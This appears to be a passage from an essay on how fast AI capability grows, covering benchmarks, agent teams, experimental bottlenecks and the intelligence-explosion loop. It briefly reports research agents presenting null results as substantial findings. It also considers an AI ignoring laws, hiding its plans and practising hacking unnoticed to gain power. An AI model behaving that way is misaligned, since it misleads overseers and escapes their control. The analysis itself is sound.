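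Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR times skilled people who are new to the job, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. Four hours for a newcomer could then be 24 minutes for an expert, which is much closer to 16 minutes. But the company data include newer models, which should have done better than Claude Mythos Preview, so the choice of whom to time probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The slow growth is also hard to interpret, because researchers who trust a model more may start giving it harder work, which would make its success rate understate its progress.

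METR rejects a curve that flattens at a ceiling because it has seen no slowdown in time horizons. But it adds that such a curve looks exponential at the start, so tiny differences in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling. We can therefore infer from time horizons that growth hasn't stopped, but almost nothing about where it might stop.

### Benchmarks and proofs in 2026

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch released the hardest set, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

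That is a nearly 800-fold improvement in the odds, from about 1:19 to 41:1. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each tenfold increase multiplied the odds by about 300, compared with the 2.7 assumed in the earlier logistic table. Companies concentrated on mathematics during this period, so effective compute for mathematics may have grown faster than average, but returns on these problems were clearly very high until nearly all of them were solved.

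ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles, puts a player into small games without explaining the rules or the goal. In March 2026 people could solve all of them, and leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 per cent on the standard setup. The 30-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, so a model can score well below its ability on a given setup.

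Benchmarks use problems whose answers are already known, but in 2026 AI also solved problems that nobody had solved. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got well ahead of Alpöge (Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

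In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can make the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, "blow up", producing infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of work for a single agent. How much of the idea came from the agents is disputed. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

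Growth in computing power doesn't explain all of this record. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident the cause wasn't faster growth in compute. METR warned that the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and that the index it used covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement.

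### What extra agents add

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam argues that adding agents mostly gets work done sooner, while the gains in solving harder problems shrink very quickly and may saturate. He therefore disagrees with the idea, encouraged by the Navier–Stokes result, that a company could solve harder problems just by running more agents. His charts compare measured gains with those assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. The measured gains are far lower even at 100 agents, and orders of magnitude lower when extrapolated to a billion.

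One of Naam's figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while each researcher ran only 60 per cent more experiments. That is about 25 per cent more experiments for each tenfold increase in tokens. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because experiments also need chips, which extra tokens don't supply, and counting experiments doesn't measure any improvement in their quality.

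Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 are better evidence for his view. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that most of the gain came from going from one agent to ten. A team of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but teams of 10 or 30 caught up when they had more time. Noam Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, said he would give teamwork less than a tenth of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof. He thought 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but OpenAI hadn't paid for an experiment to test this.

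Ord has estimated how much efficiency agents lose by working in parallel. Economists assume that *n* workers finish a job *n*^λ times as fast as one, where λ is 1 if they never get in each other's way. Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which is similar to the range for human teams. If that held for 10,000 agents, they would work between 100 and about 630 times as fast as one. A job that took them 88 hours would take a single agent between one and six years, if it could do the job at all.

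*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared notes with agents that worked separately. On ARC-AGI-3, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working separately, and this advantage grew with the size of the team. With 33 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team solved 8.0 per cent of the tasks, against 4.6 per cent for the separate agents. Teams reliably solved one task that no single agent could. In another test, four agents tried to write the smallest possible program for recognising handwritten digits. Their program took up 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best by a human and 3,160 for the best by a single agent.

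So Naam is wrong if he means that teams never solve harder problems. But the gain on ARC-AGI-3 was small compared with the later gain from better models, which within months scored 70 per cent or more on a somewhat different measure. Park and colleagues also found that separate agents could do better than a team when compute was short or there was no clear measure of progress.

Large teams of AI agents do well when the work divides into parts that a computer can check. In November 2026, Anthropic had 1,000 agents rebuild a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led the other 999. It set up a shared database within ten minutes, assigned the work, and postponed 47 statements that its helpers judged too hard. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the project, and *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство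 теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) gives a detailed account in Russian.

One agent had put the chance of proving the hardest statement at under 1 per cent. The leader later assigned about 750 agents to it, and they broke it into 2,418 smaller tasks, up to ten levels deep. They finished the whole proof in 28.7 hours, using a third of the tokens that dozens of agents had used over 11 days in September. The comparison is biased towards the larger team, which had a newer model and started with 47 results from the earlier project. It also followed a route Wiles had already found.

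Large teams help much less on other tasks. In a study by NTT Research and Harvard, each agent saw part of a national flag and the group had to agree on the country. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* reports that groups of 16 did best and larger groups split into opposing camps. *Language model teams as distributed systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) found that the gains from adding models follow the same laws as the gains from adding computers to a network, and depend on how the task can be divided.

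The returns Naam describes also depend on how well the agents work together. The software company Cursor had two groups of agents, organised differently but using the same models, build a database program from its documentation alone. With one of the models, the newer setup passed 80 per cent of the tests in four hours, while the older one went so badly wrong that Cursor paused it before the second hour. The returns may therefore rise as developers learn to organise agents, as Naam acknowledges.

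### Questions without an answer key

The best evidence that more compute helps less with open-ended work comes from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra money for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference. One scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

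The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, found nothing, and presented this as a substantial result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times but never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats to what they already had.

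Both agents also finished with more than half of the 3,000 dollars unspent. They lacked the judgement to use what they had, not compute, so a larger budget would probably have made little difference.

Two papers are limited evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had argued that AI will have little room to beat trained humans at most real tasks, helped to run the study, though they didn't mark the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but both models are now out of date. Poor judgement in mid-2026 may be a temporary stage rather than a limit, since models also did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

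### Why checking matters

Compute has bought the most where a computer can check the answer quickly, though the pattern has exceptions.

| Task | How soon someone can check the answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | At once | From about 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months |
| Computer-checked proofs | Once the program has run | Several famous problems solved |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | Within minutes | Small gains, at a higher price than human work |
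| Forecasting world events | After weeks or months | About level with the best humans |
| Open-ended AI research | After days of expert reading | Both papers rejected |

When answers can be checked, developers can have a model produce millions of solutions, keep only the correct ones, and train the next model on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives this as a reason why AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics and programming. When nobody can tell which answers are good, the same method also trains the next model on mistakes.

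Checking also makes compute more useful when a model is answering. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, 100 independent attempts include at least one success about 63 per cent of the time, and a checker lets the model find it. Without a checker, picking one of the hundred answers at random still gives only a 1 per cent chance of success, and voting for the most common answer doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

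The small gains in the table's third row come from the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1 per cent of improvement takes humans about 2,500 dollars' worth of working time, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR let six AI models spend up to 10,000 dollars per attempt. The best two improved the speed by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while humans would have managed about 4 per cent for the full budget. The best model was better value than humans up to about 3,300 dollars, but humans were better value beyond that. The volunteers had already made the training more than 20 times faster, so the easy improvements were gone, and checking results quickly doesn't help an agent that has no good ideas left to test.

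Forecasting is an exception in the other direction, because AI caught up with the best human forecasters even though the answers come slowly. It helped that developers can train models on past events. Progress may depend less on how long a new answer takes to check than on how many old answers a model can learn from.

Part of the pattern could also be an illusion caused by how researchers measure progress. They can easily see progress on an automatically marked test, while progress in judgement or taste may go unnoticed for years. Companies have also put most of their effort into mathematics and programming, partly because they can mark the results. The evidence therefore supports a claim about present methods, which turn compute into ability much more efficiently when answers can be checked. It doesn't rule out a method that could do the same for open-ended work.

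OpenAI used thousands of agents to study what happens in mouse brain cells when researchers disrupt particular genes. In 32 minutes, the agents did work that its team thought would take people months to a year. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, experts preferred their reports to a single agent's 75 per cent of the time. But only laboratory tests can show which of the leads in the reports, such as a possible link between cholesterol and brain disease, are right.

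Some tasks that would help an AI gain power are also much easier to check than others. An agent can easily tell whether a program breaks into a computer, and it can practise on its own copy of the software without anyone noticing. Genewein and colleagues cite a project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. An AI can't practise seizing a country's government in this way, so the record in mathematics is a better guide to how good AI will become at hacking than at politics.

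## How much does faster thinking help when experiments and institutions are slow?

A computer can check most proofs within hours, but it takes years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight for thinking and two for waiting on an experiment. If the researchers thought ten times as fast, the project would take 2.8 days. If they thought infinitely fast, it would still take two days, so they could never finish more than five times as fast. If half the original time was spent waiting, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed.

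Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *w* is the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and everything else goes *N* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*N*)

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

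The speed-up saturates at 1/*w*, however much compute the thinker has.

Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, argued against machines made of many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, which had to happen in sequence. He thought designers might halve that share but almost certainly couldn't cut it by two-thirds. Splitting the rest of the work among many processors could therefore make a computer only five to seven times as fast.

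### What intelligence needs from the world

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. Economists would call this the marginal return to intelligence, meaning the extra output from one more unit of it when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. In the table's first row, doubling the speed of thought from its normal level makes the project 33 per cent faster, but doubling it from 100 to 200 times normal adds only 0.5 per cent.

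The economist Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s. They aren't 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells grow at the same rate however clever the experimenter is, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner. Third, some systems, such as the weather, are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead. Fourth, laws, habits and politics limit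 what people can do, and have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Fifth, physical laws limit how fast signals travel and how many transistors fit on a chip.

He expects intelligence to loosen most of these limits over time. For example, biologists might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. He guesses that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, but is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the original time.

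Amodei's main evidence is that about one major discovery a year drives more than half the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made these discoveries sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Cleverer people might well have shortened that delay. But CRISPR's importance is much easier to see now than in the 1980s, when it was one of many unexplained features of bacteria.

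### Testing drugs on people

Clinical trials are the biggest obstacle to Amodei's forecast. *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026) reports that they take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. If the laboratory work before the trials takes another five years, doing it instantly would cut the total from twelve years to seven, a speed-up of only 1.7 times.

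The Covid-19 vaccines are an extreme case. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Designing it instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. (Moderna could work so fast only because researchers had spent decades developing the method, so thinking took up a much larger share of the whole history.)

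Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. A small benefit is hard to tell from chance, so researchers need many patients to detect it. Suppose half the people with a disease survive for a year without treatment, and a drug raises this to 55 per cent. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 patients in each of two groups, one with the drug and one without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit at the usual level of statistical significance. If the drug raised survival to 80 per cent, they would need only about 36 in each group.

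An AI that designed much better drugs would therefore make trials smaller and quicker, even if the rules stayed the same. But researchers would still have to follow patients for a year to measure one-year survival, and a drug against ageing might take decades to test unless they found an early sign that it worked. Amodei thinks a drug could get through the process in about a year. That seems possible for drugs with large, rapid effects, but much less likely for drugs that prevent slow diseases.

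Teslo also wants faster trials, but doubts that intelligence alone will bring them. Her example is a baby known as KJ, whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made for that one child. The scientists know how to do it again, but manufacturing costs, which regulation helps raise, make it hard to treat the next child. She also cites China, whose share of big Western drug companies' licensing deals rose from zero to more than half in about a decade. She treats this as a natural experiment on the value of faster trials, though China's biotech companies also gained money and experienced scientists over those years.

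Someone from an AI company told Teslo that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive", implying that it could overcome political obstacles too. The persuasion experiments offer little support for this so far, because much of the effect soon faded, whereas changing a law takes lasting support from many people with different interests.

### The bomb and the factories

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) that the United States has already tested what a group of geniuses can do. During the Second World War, it brought some of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. Mukunda uses figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*:

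| Part of the project | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium plants | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium production | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $64 million | 3% |

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on plants to make uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Only 4 per cent went on Los Alamos, where scientists designed them. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein similarly argues that German physicists weren't very far behind, but that Germany failed to build a bomb because it never turned their knowledge into an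 industry.

But the table doesn't show how much better ideas could have saved the project. The plants cost so much partly because the project paid for several methods of making bomb material at once, not knowing which would work. The two largest uranium plants used different methods and cost about half a billion dollars each. By the end of 1946 the government had shut down most of one because the other did the job more cheaply. The project had also tried and abandoned gas centrifuges, although modern centrifuges need only about a fiftieth of the electricity that the cheaper method used. A much cleverer team might have got centrifuges working sooner, but it would still have had to build and test them.

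Better designs could also get more bombs out of the same material. In the discussion below his article, Wellerstein recounts that after the first test explosion in July 1945, Oppenheimer suggested turning the uranium in the bomb later dropped on Hiroshima into several bombs of a more efficient type. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, refused because he didn't want to wait. So the scientists' ideas could make the factories' output much more useful, but they still needed the factories to produce the material.

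### When programmers write code faster

Software is a better test than a single wartime project because AI has already made one step much faster and researchers can count the output of later steps. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people develop software together. It compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier.

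| What they counted | Output with all the AI tools, relative to none |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in app stores, but people didn't use new apps more than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

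They explain the pattern with a formula for how much of a gain at one stage reaches the next. If the amount of code is multiplied by *A* and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the output of that stage is multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the amount of code rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When *σ* is 0.5, the formula is Amdahl's law, with 1 − *θ* as the share of time spent waiting. Demirer and colleagues estimate that *σ* is 0.25. With that value and a *θ* of 0.5, an infinite amount of code would raise the next stage's output by just 26 per cent, whereas under Amdahl's law it would double.

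This is a severe limit, but it assumes that programmers don't use the time they save to work on the later stages. The count of releases may also understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to, and the data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

AI companies have met the same bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that a typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that human review then became a bottleneck. Claude now also checks every proposed change. When engineers tried this check on old code, they found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

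Another company got many more changes through review by handing much of the reviewing to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. After allowing for changes that affected the whole firm, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46 per cent to AI use.

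The firm as a whole had three times as many pull requests as before but only one and a half times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of the changes than before. This is good evidence that an organisation can get more work through a bottleneck by redesigning it, even though the average review took slightly longer after developers adopted AI. But a count of reversals doesn't include code that works now and will be hard to maintain. The gain was also small and uncertain in the firm's older code.

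The redesign doesn't seem to work everywhere. In surveys and interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviews still had trouble with the volume of AI-written code, though that volume may be why they started using AI for reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in publicly available AI research code, human review becomes rarer as signs of automation increase. Companies can remove this bottleneck by taking people out of review, but then fewer people know what the code does.

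### Getting more out of slow experiments

Choosing experiments cleverly can save a lot of waiting. Suppose one of 1,000 vials is contaminated, and a test that takes a day can detect the contamination even in a mixture. Testing the vials one at a time takes about 500 days on average. A cleverer researcher tests a mixture of samples from half the vials to learn which half contains the contaminated one, then keeps halving the remaining group, and finds the vial in ten days. An even cleverer researcher numbers the vials in binary and runs ten tests at once, one for each digit position, each on a mixture of samples from all the vials with a 1 in that position. Each result gives one digit of the contaminated vial's number, so the researcher can identify the vial after one day.

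No amount of intelligence can find the vial in less than one day, because a test takes that long. Being certain of finding it also requires at least ten tests, since nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 vials. The possible gain from intelligence is smaller in most research, because scientists don't have a list of all the possible answers and can't test hundreds of them in one mixture.

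There is some evidence that AI is getting better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and had AI models suggest a next step. Another AI, which could see how the work turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the human's choice 51 per cent of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. AI might already save researchers from some wasted experiments, but its advice would usually have been worse than their own choice when they were on the right track.

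Cheap tests and simulations can replace some slow experiments. The Wright brothers tried as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel before their first powered flight in 1903. Their rival Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful, but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. According to The Korea Times, he had relied on small models whose design didn't work at full size. A simulation can mislead in the same way unless somebody has compared it with reality. AlphaFold can often save biologists months of work on a protein's shape, but it learned from well over 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years.

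Researchers can also run more experiments at once. John Gustafson made a similar argument about computers in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988). His team at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the original work had to be done in sequence, so Amdahl's law limited the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 times. The team measured speed-ups of more than 1,000 times by enlarging the problems as it added processors.

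They managed this by giving the larger machine a larger problem. Engineers with a faster computer usually simulate something in finer detail instead of finishing the old job early, and processors can share most of the extra work. If a fraction *w* of the running time on the large machine is still spent on sequential work, *N* processors do *N* − (*N* − 1)*w* times as much work as one processor could in the same time. When *w* is one fifth, 1,024 processors do about 819 times as much work.

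An AI could similarly develop hundreds of drugs at once, even if each still took seven years to test. But the trials would compete for patients. If 10,000 people a year develop the disease from the earlier example and all of them join a trial, there are enough patients each year for only three trials of drugs that raise survival to 55 per cent, or nearly 140 trials of drugs that raise it to 80 per cent.

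A higher success rate would help too. About one in ten drugs that enter trials reaches the market. If an AI chose candidates so well that five in ten did, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would take as long as before. This would make little difference to a patient who needs one particular drug, but medicine as a whole would advance much faster.

### Limits that an AI could ignore

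Anthropic gives three examples of things that more intelligence can't speed up: learning what a drug does over decades of use, holding an election before the constitution allows it, and turning a stranger into an old friend in a weekend. Biology sets the first limit, and even the most ruthless agent would have to wait. The second limit is a legal rule, which someone with enough power can break. Friendship depends on another person's consent, though a fraudster can often win a stranger's trust quickly by pretending to be someone else.

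Amodei's forecast concerns AI that respects laws and doesn't harm people. If an AI ignored both constraints, only delays set by nature would limit its speedup under Amdahl's law. Amodei estimates that the Covid vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. If he is right, an agent that cared about neither rules nor caution could have been about 4.5 times as fast.

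But breaking a rule doesn't always remove the delay. An agent that ignored the rules on clinical trials would still have to find out whether its drug worked, and Teslo calls data from human patients irreplaceable. The agent might also lose the help of hospitals and suppliers, or have to spend time hiding its plans from them. But people can work on a large project without knowing its purpose. About 130,000 people took part in the Manhattan Project, by Wellerstein's estimate, and most didn't know they were helping to build a bomb.

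Causing harm can also involve fewer slow steps than doing good. A drug company has to run trials to show that its product is safe and effective, but someone who wants to poison people does not. Jones argues that weak links in the economy will delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm.

In computer security, fixing holes has already become slower than finding them. Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security holes in important software within weeks of starting to search. Defenders have to write, test and install a fix for each one, and attackers can use the hole until they do.

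## Can AI research outrun its own diminishing returns?

AI research has fewer slow steps than medical research, because its experiments run on computers and many finish within hours. Unlike a better heart drug, a better AI can also help to build the next one. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this loop, which speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

Research tends to get harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the number of researchers in several industries with the pace of progress. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips has fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas*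 (2017), so it halves roughly every ten years. The 2020 paper found that research productivity was falling in every area it examined.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman drew the opposite lesson from the semiconductor figures. Research effort grew 18-fold (just over four doublings), while computing power grew about a millionfold (about twenty doublings), so each doubling of research effort went with nearly five doublings of computing power. Once AI does the research, a company can turn that computing power into more researchers by running more AIs, which it couldn't do when the researchers were human.

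In 1996 Yudkowsky described an extreme version, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research and the researchers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If each doubling needed about 15 per cent more work than the one before, as the trend found by Bloom and colleagues implies, speed would still become infinite after only 4.7 years.

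Nothing like this could happen with real chips, because someone has to build the factories. Shulman argues that diminishing returns to research don't by themselves stop the loop. But the fivefold return comes from hardware. An AI that improves AI without waiting for new factories has to do it through software, where the return may be much lower.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort, then

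growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here λ is the return to research effort. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Now suppose that AI does the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The formula becomes

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

As *A* rises, its growth rate falls if λ is smaller than β and rises if λ is larger. With β = 1, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by about 19 per cent if λ = 0.7 and raises it by about 15 per cent if λ = 1.2. The table shows how long successive doublings take if the first takes a year.

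| | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fifth doubling | 28 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Tenth doubling | 78 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold) | 30 years | 10 years | 6 years |

Even in the first column *A* never reaches a ceiling. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is always another one.

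The value of λ depends on what a better AI adds. If it only adds more copies working side by side, λ is probably well below 1, since Ord's estimate for teams of agents was 0.5 to 0.7. If it makes the same agents think twice as fast, they get in each other's way no more than before, and λ could be close to 1. It could be higher still if better AIs also have better ideas.

In the last column, the formula makes *A* infinite after 7.7 years, which is impossible. Ord traces such results to the formula's assumption that every improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, developers have to train a new model before it can help. He shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless this delay shrinks rapidly towards zero, but it can still be faster than exponential. If each generation takes three months, and the first doubles capability, the second triples it, the third quadruples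 it and so on, capability grows 120-fold in a year but is still finite at every date.

### Intelligence that improves itself

The central question is how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, which Yudkowsky calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. In his 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he divides the speed of progress into three parts: how good the nearby opportunities are, how much computing power and how many trials the mind can spend exploring them, and how well it uses those resources. Science improved people's methods of thinking, but their brains stayed almost the same. An AI could improve the part that does the thinking, and so use its resources better in every later round.

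He expected the result to be abrupt. Either improvements would soon stop producing further improvements, or the AI would get far ahead of everyone within weeks or hours. He thought a smooth course between the two was unlikely because it would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

In the formula, the middle course is much wider than this suggests. With β still at 1, the loop fades when λ is 0.9 and accelerates when λ is 1.1. The two loops diverge in the very long run, but they look rather alike over ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, which takes about 14 years in the first case and 7.5 in the second. Yudkowsky could answer that a smooth formula leaves out sudden insights. He expected stretches of easy improvements followed by hard ones, and one large discovery at the right moment could matter more than the average return.

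The philosopher David Thorstad has given five reasons to doubt that self-improvement would produce sustained, accelerating growth. He argues that such a strong claim needs unusually strong evidence, that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow step can hold up the whole process, that physical limits must eventually constrain growth, and that performance has usually grown much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The second reason is already in the formula as β, and the fourth may apply only far above human level. The fifth depends on the scale used to measure performance, as with chess programs. None of the five shows that λ is smaller than β, but they do show that Good needed an argument for his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

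If Ed Felten's chess comparison on the CITP blog holds, the loop would fade faster than in any column of the table. Each time intelligence doubled, the growth rate would fall to slightly more than half its previous level.

### How strong is the loop in 2026?

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He relied largely on figures from the AI companies. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completed none of them alone. OpenAI's researchers had also greatly increased their use of AI without running many more experiments. Naam also notes that Anthropic credits more powerful AI with maintaining the current pace of progress, which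 suggests that some of its help only offsets the growing difficulty.

Several of these figures measure how much AI can do alone, not how strong the loop is. An AI that needs human help every 15 minutes still strengthens the loop if researchers get more done with it than without it. Conversely, Naam stresses that even an AI doing all the research might face returns too low for an explosion.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a calculation whose steps can each be disputed separately. The paper measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

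1. The efficiency of AI algorithms was roughly tripling every year. The companies' staff and their chips for experiments were also roughly tripling. The return to research is therefore about 1, meaning that doubling research effort doubles efficiency.
2. Multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, each ECI point must then raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.
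4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent.

On these figures, the loop is somewhat more than half as strong as it needs to be. Naam's estimate would put it at between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs.

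The true figure could be lower than 9 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers very probably overestimated their gains, and engineering is only one part of research. The figure could also be higher now, because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the first eight points made engineers only 1.4 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the later points would have added about 14 per cent each, which is almost enough.

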